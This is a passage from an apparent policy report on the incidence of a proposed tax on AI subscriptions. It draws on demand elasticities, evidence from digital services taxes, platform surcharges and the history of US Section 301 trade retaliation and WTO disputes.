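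With straight-line demand, pass-through is about 8 per cent at a cost of 15 cents per dollar and about 30 per cent at 58 cents. With constant elasticity, it is 100 per cent at any cost above zero. Pass-through therefore depends much more on the shape of demand than on the exact cost, and nobody knows the shape of demand for AI.

The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate from its weekly sales that the elasticity for a typical model version is about 0.7. That is oddly low, because it means a company could raise its price by 10 per cent, lose about 7 per cent of its sales and take in more money while serving fewer customers. Either companies charge less than they profitably could, perhaps to win customers, or the estimate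 is too low. Zhang and colleagues warn that it will be too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss.

They also looked for a sudden price change to get a cleaner measurement. The obvious candidate was January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, but those rivals barely changed theirs. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of the price elasticity of demand just above 1. Neither study can show how demand would change if prices rose well above today's.

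Customers may also differ in how they respond to higher prices. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter traffic, reports that businesses with critical work will pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. If so, a levy that raised prices would cost these businesses more and lead more hobbyists to switch.

### Competition, world prices and scarce chips

Competition between companies that all owe the levy increases pass-through. In the extreme case, rivals have already pushed the price down to the $8 cost, so none of them can absorb the levy without making a loss. The price rises to $8.25 and customers pay the whole levy. Competition from companies that do not owe the levy reduces pass-through, because a taxed company that raises its price will lose customers to them.

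The market for AI is somewhere between monopoly and this extreme. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, measures concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. Open-weight models, which a levy would often miss, offer less competition than their prices suggest. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from closed models, even though these cost six times as much on average.

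A company that charges the same price worldwide will pass on very little of a single country's levy. If Poland accounts for 2 per cent of its sales, a 3 per cent Polish levy affects its pricing like a worldwide tax of 0.06 per cent. Even with constant elasticity, the $24 price would rise by only about 1.4 cents. Customers in Chicago and Warsaw would both pay this increase, and Poland would collect 72 cents on each Polish subscription. Polish customers lose this protection if the company keeps its list price and adds a surcharge to their bills.

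When computing capacity is scarce, local customers pay more of the levy. In EconoFact's example, Facebook can serve Britain without serving fewer customers elsewhere. An AI company that is short of chips cannot, because capacity used for Warsaw is not available for Chicago. The real cost of serving a Polish subscriber is then what the same chips would have earned from someone else. If that is $20 instead of $8, and demand is again linear with a price of $24 before the levy, the levy raises the price by 31 cents and pass-through rises from 17 to 42 per cent. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when it rented so much at short notice. If thirty countries introduced the levy together, companies would have fewer untaxed customers to turn to and would pay more of it themselves.

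A glut of chips would have the reverse effect. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to paying for computing power while its customers can leave at any time. If demand fell short, it would still have to pay for idle chips. Serving an extra customer would then cost it little, which would put it much closer to Facebook's position.

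### Imports of digital services after countries adopted DSTs

The broadest evidence comes from *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper that uses data on services traded between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2023. It compares imports before and after a country adopted a DST, between countries that did and did not adopt one, and between digital and non-digital services. The last comparison controls for anything that affected all of a country's imports from a partner in the same way, such as a recession.

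Hebous and colleagues find a statistically significant fall in digital imports relative to other services after a digital services tax (DST). They report the effect year by year rather than as a single percentage. Customers would have had no reason to buy less if foreign companies had absorbed the tax, so they take the fall as a sign that prices rose, but acknowledge that it "does not identify incidence cleanly".

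Import data are uncertain evidence of whether prices rose. They measure the money that crossed the border, so a price rise lowers recorded imports only if customers cut their purchases by a larger percentage than the price increased. At an elasticity of 0.7, a price rise would have increased recorded imports. A company that started billing local customers through a local subsidiary would also reduce recorded imports without changing its prices.

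The study's choice of services is a bigger concern. Its digital category covers telecommunications, computer and information services. In trade statistics, that category includes cloud computing, which most DSTs do not tax, but not advertising, which most do. The category would fit AI subscriptions well, but a fall in services that DSTs mostly do not tax is hard to attribute to DSTs, so the study is only weak evidence that customers paid.

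### The surcharges companies announced

Companies' announcements are more direct evidence of who pays. In August 2019 Amazon told French sellers that it would raise their fees by 3 per cent because of France's new 3 per cent tax, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). Amazon's main fee is around 15 per cent of the sale price, so the fee on a €100 item would rise from €15 to €15.45. A year later Amazon announced a 2 per cent fee increase for British sellers, according to *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax?* by the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that favours VAT over digital services taxes.

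Apple responded to digital services taxes by reducing what it pays app developers in the UK, France and Italy and raising app prices in Turkey, according to *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* by Michel, who opposes these taxes.

Google adds a separate charge to advertisers' bills. Meta did not do this until 2026, when it announced "location fees" from 1 July that match each country's tax rate, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026).

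| Country | DST rate | Google's surcharge | Meta's fee from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| UK | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Google's charges, which Hebous and colleagues list, are lower than the tax in France and Italy. Both companies base their fees on the audience's location rather than the advertiser's, so a Polish furniture maker that advertises in Italy pays the charge for Italy's tax.

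These surcharges are weaker evidence than they seem that advertisers bear the tax, because Google and Meta sell most advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay €1.03 for a click can bid €1.00 when a 3 per cent fee is added. If all advertisers do that, the total price stays the same and Google pays the tax through lower bids. Customers can't offset a surcharge on a posted price, such as $20 for Claude Pro, by bidding less.

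Companies may also set prices for political reasons. EconoFact notes that a company might absorb a tax to win local goodwill, or raise prices conspicuously to persuade people that locals pay the tax. Meta covered the French tax for about seven years before it began charging advertisers for it. Meta said it wanted to "align with industry standards", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes*. If that is the real reason, a company may be more willing to add a surcharge once its rivals have one, and AI companies would have well-known examples to follow.

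### Estimates of who paid

Only one study has followed a DST from the platform to the shopper. In *Navigating the Amazon*, which received funding from the Austrian Science Fund, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025) examined what Amazon charges independent sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods. They compared France, Italy, Spain and the UK with Germany, which had no DST, between December 2017 and February 2022. On average, these fees rose by about half the amount of the tax, but Amazon passed on the whole tax in France and Spain, more than the whole tax in the UK and little or nothing in Italy. In a later version, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that Amazon raised the fees by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries.

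The paper also compares the prices of the same products sold by independent sellers using Amazon's delivery service and by Amazon itself. The tax applied only to the independent sellers' fees, and their prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 per cent relative to Amazon's. In France, Spain and the UK, shoppers paid an extra 1.1 to 2.7 euros or pounds for each euro or pound of tax, according to the 2025 version.

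New books provided a useful check because the law in France and Spain limits changes to their prices. Langenmayr and Muddasani found no effect on new books in those countries.

A tax of 2 or 3 per cent on fees still seems unlikely to have caused all of this. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded up and that Amazon changed other fees. But the British, Italian and Spanish taxes all began between January 2020 and January 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting deliveries and small sellers may have faced larger cost increases than Amazon did. French judges have since ruled that the French tax does not cover the delivery service (VATupdate, *French Court Rules Amazon Prime Exempt from Digital Services Tax*, 2025), so Amazon may have passed on a tax in France that it did not owe on that service.

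*Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021), an older study of Amazon, found lower pass-through. Shoppers paid about 45 per cent of two ordinary fee increases that applied to only some products, and sellers absorbed the rest. Together, the studies indicate that Amazon passed on most of the tax in most countries, but they do not show how sellers and shoppers divided it.

Opponents of DSTs often cite a more extreme estimate for France, in which consumers pay 55 per cent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms pay 40 per cent and the digital companies pay only 5 per cent. The forecast predates the tax, so it reflects assumptions about prices rather than what companies did. The Amazon results are roughly consistent with the small share it assigns to digital companies, but they cover only one company, which has a lot of power over its sellers.

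The technology industry also makes the opposite claim, with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies, saying the burden of DSTs falls "overwhelmingly on American firms". According to Wham (2026), in *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*, DSTs in five European countries cost American companies more than $13 billion between 2020 and 2025. That figure is the tax companies paid, without subtracting anything they recovered through higher prices. As in the monopoly example, a company can lose about that much profit even when it passes on the tax. But it would lose nothing if competition had already removed its excess profit, so CCIA cannot work out the loss from tax receipts alone.

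Business groups have also paid for research on withholding taxes. Hebous and colleagues describe an Oxford Economics forecast for the International Chamber of Commerce that lower trade, investment and growth could cancel out the revenue from taxing cross-border services. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for higher taxes on multinationals, replied that the forecast exaggerates the costs and understates how much these taxes protect the rest of the tax system. Neither side has data from countries that have tried the new rules.

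### From advertising and marketplaces to subscriptions

The monopoly example describes a company that sells only AI subscriptions better than it describes Amazon, because such a company has only one group of customers. Amazon earns money from both sellers and shoppers, and economists who study such businesses predict that it might respond to a tax on sellers by relying more on shoppers for revenue, perhaps even cutting sellers' fees. Langenmayr and Muddasani checked this by looking at the price of Amazon Prime, its membership for shoppers. The price changed only once, in August 2022, and it changed in Germany, which has no DST, at the same time as in the countries that have one.

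Three differences suggest that AI companies would pass on more of a levy than advertising companies do: AI costs more to serve, capacity is scarce, and customers pay posted prices. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent losses matter less, because past spending on training does not change which price is most profitable today.

VAT could provide a direct test of who pays, because many countries already charge it on AI. If a company advertises a price of $20 and adds VAT at the checkout, customers pay the whole tax unless the company lowers the $20. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing pre-tax prices before and after a country began collecting the tax. Zhang and colleagues found that the posted price of a closed model on OpenRouter changed in fewer than 5 per cent of months, so companies probably don't adjust prices each time a country changes its tax rules. However, many buyers on OpenRouter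 are businesses that can reclaim VAT, so the companies had little reason to react.

Research on VAT in other industries gives mixed results. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite a study of Finnish and Swedish restaurants in which some passed on an entire tax cut and others did not change their prices. Fixed monthly prices could lead AI companies to differ in the same way. Adding 3 per cent to $20 gives an awkward $20.60, so a company might keep the price at $20 for a while and then move to $22. It could also keep the price and allow subscribers fewer messages, an effective price rise that would not show up in price surveys.

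Streaming is the closest parallel among subscription businesses. In May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator required large streaming platforms to contribute 15 per cent of their Canadian revenue to local programmes. Less than two weeks later, according to KPMG, the government ordered a review because it feared higher subscription prices. That concern is not evidence that platforms would pass the charge on to subscribers.

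On balance, a finance ministry should expect customers to pay most of a small levy on AI billed by use, where a percentage surcharge is easy to add. Google, which sells its own AI models, already adds such surcharges for advertising. Pass-through on monthly plans is harder to predict and would probably be slower. The levy would be small next to the fall in AI prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI on OpenRouter falls by about 70 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent levy that customers paid in full would offset about nine days of that decline.

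### Local firms that use AI

Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so local firms would be the first to pay higher prices. Suppose a Polish software company spends 1 million zlotys a year on Claude and Anthropic adds a 3 per cent surcharge. The company pays an extra 30,000 zlotys, which it cannot reclaim as it could VAT. It can deduct the surcharge as a business expense, which saves it 5,700 zlotys in Polish corporate income tax. Its net cost is 24,300 zlotys, which is also all the treasury gains.

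The company can recover this from its own customers if it competes mainly with other Polish firms that use AI just as heavily, because they all face the same increase and can raise their prices too. It probably cannot if it competes with German firms that pay no levy. For a company that spends 10 per cent of its revenue on AI, a 3 per cent surcharge is 0.3 per cent of revenue, or 6 per cent of profit if its profit margin is 5 per cent. Exporters are in the same position as firms competing with untaxed rivals, because governments refund VAT on exports but have no similar way to refund a levy included in a firm's costs.

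The cost can also grow as businesses pass it on, which economists call cascading. If the software company sets its prices by adding 20 per cent to its costs, the 30,000 zlotys become 36,000 for its customers, who may add a margin of their own. To show how small firms depend on several digital services at once, Tax Foundation gives the example of a three-room guesthouse in the south of France that finds its guests online. The owner may pay more for both advertising and booking commissions.

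Small firms would probably pay more of the levy than large ones. A bank that spends millions on AI negotiates its own contract and can ask the provider to absorb the surcharge, while a five-person design studio pays the posted price. Small sellers in Canada had this experience with Amazon. Reevely's *Who pays the DST when you buy on Amazon Marketplace?* describes a business owner, Peter Moon, whose company sells no digital services. He reckons that the digital services tax in his Amazon fees costs enough each month to hire another employee.

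## How the United States turns a foreign tax into a trade penalty

If a levy provokes American tariffs, much of the cost will fall on exporters who don't sell AI or buy much of it. The usual legal basis for such tariffs is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade agency, to penalise foreign practices it finds unfair to American commerce. USTR opens the case, decides whether the country is at fault and chooses the penalty.

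### From complaint to tariff

Any interested person can ask USTR to investigate, and USTR then has 45 days to decide whether to open a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. USTR can also open a case on its own initiative, as it did against digital services taxes. When it opens a case, it must ask the foreign government for consultations. It then collects written comments, usually holds hearings, and normally has 12 months from the opening to reach a decision. Any penalty must begin within 30 days of an adverse decision, but USTR can delay it by up to 180 days if it thinks talks might settle the dispute, according to another Congressional Research Service briefing.

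The statute, codified as *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), normally requires USTR to act if a foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or if it burdens American commerce and is "unjustifiable", meaning that it violates the international legal rights of the United States. USTR may also act if a practice burdens American commerce and is "unreasonable or discriminatory". A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international rule, as long as it is "otherwise unfair and inequitable". Commerce includes services, so USTR could find that almost any foreign tax American AI companies pay meets this test.

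USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2021) records the whole procedure as applied to India's 2 per cent tax on foreign companies' digital revenue. USTR opened the case on 2 June 2020, received more than 380 written submissions and held consultations with India in November. On 6 January 2021 it found against the tax. It proposed tariffs at the end of March and held hearings in May. On 2 June, the last day allowed, it adopted and suspended a 25 per cent tariff on 26 categories of Indian goods, including shrimp, basmati rice, gold necklaces and bentwood chairs.

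The statute lets USTR choose goods from any industry, even one unrelated to digital taxes, such as shrimp farming. USTR can therefore pick exports that Americans can easily buy elsewhere, or whose producers have influence with their own government.

USTR can investigate a tax before it becomes law. Its ten targets in June 2020 included taxes that governments were only considering, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes* (2020). In March 2021, USTR dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia because none had adopted the tax. Poland's draft digital tax could therefore already attract an investigation.

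The tariffs expire after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue them. Those USTR imposed on Chinese goods in 2018 were still in force in March 2026.

### The case against digital services taxes

USTR investigated France's tax in 2019 and the other ten a year later. It found against France, Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK, concluding that their taxes discriminated against American companies, departed from accepted principles of international taxation and burdened American commerce. In the Indian case, its concerns about tax principles were that the tax might apply outside India, applied to revenue instead of income, and might be meant to punish particular technology companies for their success.

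The discrimination charge drew on which companies had to pay. The *Report on the United Kingdom's Digital Services Tax*, republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington, sets out the British revenue thresholds. Suppose two online marketplaces each earn £100 million from British users. An American one with £2 billion of marketplace revenue worldwide owes 2 per cent on its British revenue above the exempt £25 million, or £1.5 million. A British one with £400 million worldwide is below the £500 million threshold and owes nothing. The choice of taxed services has a similar effect, because American companies lead in search, social media and online marketplaces, while a British retailer that sells its own goods online does not owe the tax.

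This accurately describes who pays, but it is weaker proof of discrimination, because a British or Chinese marketplace with £2 billion of revenue would owe the same £1.5 million. If a tax is discriminatory whenever Americans are the largest sellers, no country could tax the largest companies in any industry Americans lead without discriminating.

USTR had a much easier case against India, whose tax applied only to non-resident companies. India's tax is also the closest precedent for an AI levy because it covered software-as-a-service, meaning software that customers use online for a fee, and a Claude subscription fits that description.

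### How USTR chose the size of the tariffs

In March 2021, USTR proposed tariffs intended to collect about as much from each country's exporters as that country was expected to collect from American companies. The trade lawyer Terence Stewart (2021) explains the calculation in *U.S. Section 301 investigations on digital services taxes by trading partners*. USTR estimated that American companies would pay the UK up to $325 million a year, and a 25 per cent tariff on $1.3 billion of goods would raise the same amount.

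The final lists in June were shorter, according to Global Compliance News, a legal news site. At 2019 trade levels, the tariffs would have raised about $523 million a year from the six countries, or 59 per cent of the $880 million that USTR expected American companies to pay in tax.

| Country | Expected annual DST from US companies | Goods on the final list | Tariff revenue at 25% | Tariff revenue as a share of DST |
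|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | $45m | $65m | $16m | 36% |
| India | $55m | $119m | $30m | 54% |
| Italy | $140m | $386m | $97m | 69% |
| Spain | $155m | $324m | $81m | 52% |
| Turkey | $160m | $310m | $78m | 48% |
| UK | $325m | $887m | $222m | 68% |

In the Indian notice, USTR says only that it considered estimates of the tax and the tariff revenue, which does not explain the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigations*, USTR had also narrowed its proposed tariffs on France from $2.4 billion of goods, including dairy products, sparkling wine and handbags, to a final list of only certain cosmetics, soaps and leather goods. The seven final lists covered about $3.4 billion of goods, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion for France.

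Under the March formula, an AI levy that took $30 million a year from American companies would put $120 million of exports at risk. But USTR did not have to use that formula, because the statute requires a penalty equivalent to the burden on American commerce only when action is mandatory, and USTR brought the digital tax cases under the discretionary test. USTR chose to be proportionate in 2021, and another administration could choose differently.

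The United States never collected these tariffs. It suspended them, then dropped them in deals under which the countries promised to withdraw their taxes once Pillar One took effect. In February 2025, according to the trade law firm ST&R, President Trump told USTR to decide whether to reopen six of the seven cases, all except India's.

### What changed in 2026

For most of 2025 the administration hardly needed Section 301. It imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a declared emergency but no investigation or hearing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reports that USTR then turned to Section 301 to pursue the same aims.

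Trump also announced a 10 per cent tariff on nearly all imports under another law, which allowed it for 150 days. Bloomberg Government's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties* quotes Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative: "The policy remains the same. The tools may change". Greer suggested that later investigations could target countries over digital services taxes.

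USTR opened two broad investigations in March. One concerned excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies. The other examined whether 59 countries and the EU do enough to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to the law firm Dorsey. In July, as the 150 days were running out, the administration announced Section 301 tariffs on goods from about 60 countries over forced labour.

On 25 November Greer ruled against 14 of the 16 economies in the manufacturing case. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the USTR proposed tariffs of 15 per cent on EU goods, up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods and up to 25 per cent on Indian goods. Any existing Section 301 tariffs would reduce the EU rate, which suggests that the July tariffs on EU goods were in force by then.

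| Measure | Latest step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-powers tariffs | Supreme Court ruling, February | Struck down |
| Temporary 10% tariff | Announced in February | 150-day limit passed in July |
| Section 301 tariffs over forced labour | Announced in July | Probably in force, at least for the EU |
| Section 301 tariffs over manufacturing capacity | Findings on 14 economies, 25 November | Proposed; comments due 5 January and hearings on 25 January 2027 |
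| Section 301 case on EU treatment of US technology firms | Announced by Trump on 24 July | Formal opening unconfirmed |
| Section 301 case on Brazil, including digital trade | Proposed changes to the penalty, November | Penalty decided and under revision |

These cases have little to do with digital taxes, but they change the risk for a country considering an AI levy. The procedure gives more warning than an emergency tariff, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration talked of an "accelerated timeframe", and the manufacturing findings took only eight and a half months. The possible penalty is also far larger. In 2021 USTR planned to tax $887 million of British goods, whereas in 2026 it proposed to tax nearly all EU goods, again using the discretionary test (USTR 2026).

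USTR cannot legally use a finding about manufacturing to punish a tax on AI, but it can bargain over both at once. It has offered India a tariff of 17 per cent instead of 25 if the two countries reach a suitable trade agreement. In such a deal it could also ask for a promise not to tax AI, and it would not need to open a case about the tax to do so. The manufacturing case exposes South Korea to this pressure, and Poland as a member of the EU. The UK, Canada, Brazil and Australia are not targets of that case.

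Trump announced the EU technology investigation a day after the EU fined Google €890 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers. The 12-month limit begins only when USTR formally opens a case, and it is unclear whether it has.

The dispute centres on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, welcomed the investigation and described the EU's fines as "resource-extractive" (ITIF 2026). *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), an earlier ITIF paper, set out a legal argument for such a case. A competition fine differs from a tax that every large seller owes, because a company can avoid the fine by changing what it does.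 But if USTR found that the act discriminates because its size limits catch mainly American companies, it could apply the same reasoning to an AI levy with a high revenue threshold.

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) also continues to investigate foreign taxes. In October 2026, it began examining whether the EU's carbon import tax harms American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*.

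### Penalties on services

Tariffs apply only to goods, but USTR can also respond to a tax on services by targeting foreign services. In December 2025 it told the EU on social media that "U.S. law permits the assessment of fees or restrictions on foreign services", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. It named DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and the French AI developer Mistral AI as companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Bloomberg News' *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* adds Accenture, Siemens and Spotify.

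USTR has the legal power to charge fees on foreign services but has been slow to use it. In 2019 it considered fees on French services and left them out of the final penalty. Such fees would be awkward to collect because services do not pass through customs. Many large European companies also serve American customers through American subsidiaries, so USTR would have to decide, for example, whether a contract with SAP's American subsidiary counts as a German service. Poland would face much the same problems in taxing Claude.

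USTR has a simpler option in some industries. It can restrict or refuse a federal permit that a foreign service company needs, as long as the permit was granted or still pending after the case began. That could hurt a bank, an airline or a telecoms company, but software companies generally need no such permit.

The threat matters most to countries such as the UK, which sells more services than goods to the United States. It also creates a problem for governments with their own AI industry. If France taxed American AI companies, the penalty could fall on Mistral, the company it most wants to compete with them.

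The statute also allows the president to direct action in "any other area of pertinent relations" with the country. This might include export licences for AI chips, which a country building its own data centres would need. In 2025 Congress also considered Section 899, a separate tax penalty on investors from countries with digital services taxes.

### Would the charge hold up at the World Trade Organization?

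The World Trade Organization (WTO) has its own rules against discrimination in services, set out in the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article II requires a country to treat suppliers from one member no worse than those from any other country, and Article XVII requires it to treat them no worse than its own suppliers. Both articles also cover rules that don't mention nationality but disadvantage foreign suppliers in practice.

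The tax scholar Claudio Cipollini thinks the United States would probably win a case under these articles (*The U.S. Paradox in Responding To Digital Services Taxes*, 2025). A WTO panel can find a tax discriminatory if it applies to one service but not to another that competes for the same customers. Cipollini thinks revenue thresholds act as a proxy for nationality, because the largest digital companies are mostly American. Exemptions also strengthen the US case. Italy taxes a marketplace that connects buyers and sellers but not a retailer that sells its own goods online, although shoppers may see little difference between the two.

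Cipollini also objects that local companies can deduct the tax from their taxable profits, while a foreign company with no local profits cannot. At Poland's 19 per cent corporate tax rate, a Polish company that paid 1 million zlotys in digital tax would save 190,000 on its corporate tax. However, a foreign company can often deduct the same payment as a business cost at home, which reduces its disadvantage.

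The American case is weaker than Cipollini suggests. Article XVII applies only to the service sectors a country listed in its commitments, subject to any conditions it attached. Countries that joined in the 1990s were not considering chatbots, so a panel would have to decide whether AI subscriptions belong under computer services or another entry. Article XIV may also offer a defense, although Cipollini says no exception clearly covers a measure meant to raise revenue. The article allows a country to treat foreign suppliers differently to ensure the "equitable or effective" collection of direct taxes, which the agreement defines as taxes on income or capital. Whether a tax on gross revenue qualifies is debatable, and the exception does not excuse a breach of Article II.

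Even a clear win at the WTO would give the taxing country little protection. The WTO's appeals body has had no members since the end of November 2020 because the United States blocked new appointments. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can block it indefinitely by appealing "into the void". Cipollini presents this as a loss for the United States, which cannot enforce a ruling against digital taxes, but the countries that levy those taxes lose at least as much. If South Korea won a ruling that American tariffs over its AI levy broke WTO rules, the United States could appeal and keep collecting the tariffs.

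American law also allows USTR to impose a penalty after a ruling that the levy is lawful, though it no longer requires one. USTR could still call the levy unreasonable, since a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international rule. The EU, China, Canada, Australia and others have set up a substitute appeals system, but it cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

The WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions is even less secure. Its 2024 extension was due to end by 31 March 2026, so the moratorium still binds members only if they have renewed it since.

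The moratorium should make little difference to most AI levies, because it covers customs duties, not internal taxes. An Australian tax on the revenue of all companies that sell AI to Australians would be an internal tax. But if Australia taxed only foreign sellers and collected the tax each time a customer bought access, the United States could argue that it was in effect a customs duty.

### What would make an AI levy easier or harder to attack

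A country cannot design a tax that rules out an American case, because USTR decides what is unreasonable. The tax's design can still affect how persuasive the case is to other governments and to the American importers who testify at hearings about what a tariff would cost them.

Importing countries start from a worse position with frontier AI than they did with social media or search. There are few serious suppliers outside the United States and China, so even a levy with no thresholds would collect most of its revenue from American companies. The best defence is to tax everyone who sells the same thing. If a Polish cloud company runs the Chinese model Kimi K3 for local customers, it competes with Anthropic and should owe the levy on those sales. Moonshot, which developed the model, should owe it on any access it sells directly. A levy that applied to Anthropic but not to Moonshot would be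 hard to defend under Article II, and even harder to defend to the US government.

A country with no AI companies of its own has a small legal advantage, because Article XVII protects foreign suppliers from worse treatment than local ones, and such a country has few local suppliers to favour. France, which has its own AI companies, would find it harder to make that argument.

Lower thresholds would weaken the charge of discrimination. If Poland applied the €1 billion threshold from its draft digital tax, few AI sellers from outside the United States and China would be likely to pay. A threshold of €1 million in local AI sales would cover many more companies and probably add little revenue, but it would make it much harder to claim that Poland had chosen its thresholds to spare local firms.

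Poland's planned offsets would do more damage. Suppose a Polish company and an American one each had 1 billion zlotys of taxable AI revenue in Poland and owed 30 million at 3 per cent. If the Polish company paid 30 million in Polish corporate income tax, the offset would cancel its levy. The American company, with almost no taxable profit in Poland, would owe the full 30 million unless it invested there. Large American companies might welcome the offset for investment, but the offsets would give USTR a clear example of two companies with the same sales and very different tax bills.

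Some objections are easy to avoid. The UK adopted its tax on 22 July 2020 but charged it from 1 April, which made it retroactive by almost four months. A new levy could start after parliament passes it. A government could also answer part of the complaint about taxing revenue by copying the British alternative for companies with low profit margins. It could do little about the complaint that the tax reaches companies with no local office, because the levy is meant to reach them.

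How a government explains the levy also matters. In 2020 USTR asked whether digital taxes were meant to penalise companies for their commercial success, and a minister's promise to seize Anthropic's excess profits would be evidence of that intent. It would be safer to present the levy as a modest charge on a growing form of consumption. That description is probably also more accurate, because local customers may end up paying much of the levy.

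VAT is the way of taxing AI least exposed to a trade penalty, because domestic and foreign sellers charge it at the same rate. A withholding tax above the limit in a tax treaty with the United States would violate American legal rights, so USTR could call it unjustifiable and would then normally have to act. The same would apply if Canada or South Korea charged a customs duty on AI, because both have promised in trade agreements not to. A penalty would be more likely in these cases, but the statute would require USTR to keep it equivalent to the burden on American commerce. That limit does not apply when USTR finds a levy merely unreasonable.

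## What happened to countries that taxed digital services

Since 2019 the United States has threatened at least eight countries with tariffs over their digital services taxes (DSTs), but it has apparently never collected a tariff for that reason alone. In July 2026 five of the eight still charged their DST at the full rate, Turkey charged a reduced rate, and Canada and India had dropped theirs. No government has yet had such a dispute over an AI levy, so these cases are the best available guide to how the United States might respond to one.

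### The record by country

| Country | Tax | American threat | Tariff collected over the tax | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% from 2019 | 25% on about $1.3bn of goods | None | Kept; government held back from a higher rate |
| UK | 2% from 2020 | 25% on $887m of goods | None | Kept alongside a trade deal in 2025 |
| Italy | 3% from 2020 | 25% on $386m of goods | None | Kept and widened in 2025 |
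| Spain | 3% from 2021 | 25% on $324m of goods | None | Kept |
| Austria | 5% from 2020 | 25% on $65m of goods | None | Kept |
| Turkey | 7.5% from 2020 | 25% on $310m of goods | None | Cut to 5% for 2026, with 2.5% due in 2027 |
| India | 6% on advertising from 2016, 2% on other online sales from 2020 | 25% on $119m of goods, over the 2% tax | None | Repealed in 2024 and 2025 |
| Canada | 3%, first payments due in June 2025 | End of trade talks and a new tariff | None | Withdrawn before the first payments |
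| Pakistan | 5% on foreign sellers, 2025 | General pressure during trade talks | None | Suspended in July 2025 |
| Poland | 3%, planned for January 2027 | 100% on all goods | None | Draft only |

The table covers only penalties for digital services taxes. Most of these countries also faced the general tariffs that the United States imposed on nearly all its trading partners in 2025.

### France and the countries that settled

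France came closest to testing an American threat. USTR ruled against the French tax in December 2019 and proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on French goods, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The two governments agreed a truce in January 2020, and France put off collecting the tax until the end of the year. By then the proposed tariffs had fallen to 25 per cent and were due to begin on 6 January 2021. France sent companies their tax bills a few weeks before that date, and USTR suspended the tariffs instead of collecting them.

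The timing helped France. USTR was finishing its cases against other countries and wanted a coordinated response to all of them, and President Trump's first term had two weeks left. The change of president didn't end the dispute. USTR (2021) said in March that six more countries could still face action, and EconoFact notes that the Biden and Trump administrations both strongly opposed these taxes.

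According to ST&R, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK reached a settlement with the United States on 21 October 2021, and Turkey and India accepted the same terms in November. All seven promised to withdraw their taxes once Pillar One took effect. It has not, so the five European countries have kept collecting them.

The five governments have collected more from these taxes each year. Their combined receipts rose from $1.6 billion in 2021 to $3.6 billion in 2025, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), though these totals are approximate because the French figures are budget estimates. The tax rates stayed the same, so these governments gained a lot of revenue without doing anything new for Washington to object to.

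The UK has gained the most from taxing digital services, raising about $1.2 billion in 2025. Its May 2025 trade deal with the United States does not cover the tax, although the tax was an obvious target. *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025) points out that, according to the press release, the tax "remains unchanged". The UK made other concessions, including easier access for American beef and ethanol, which may have been in exchange for keeping the tax.

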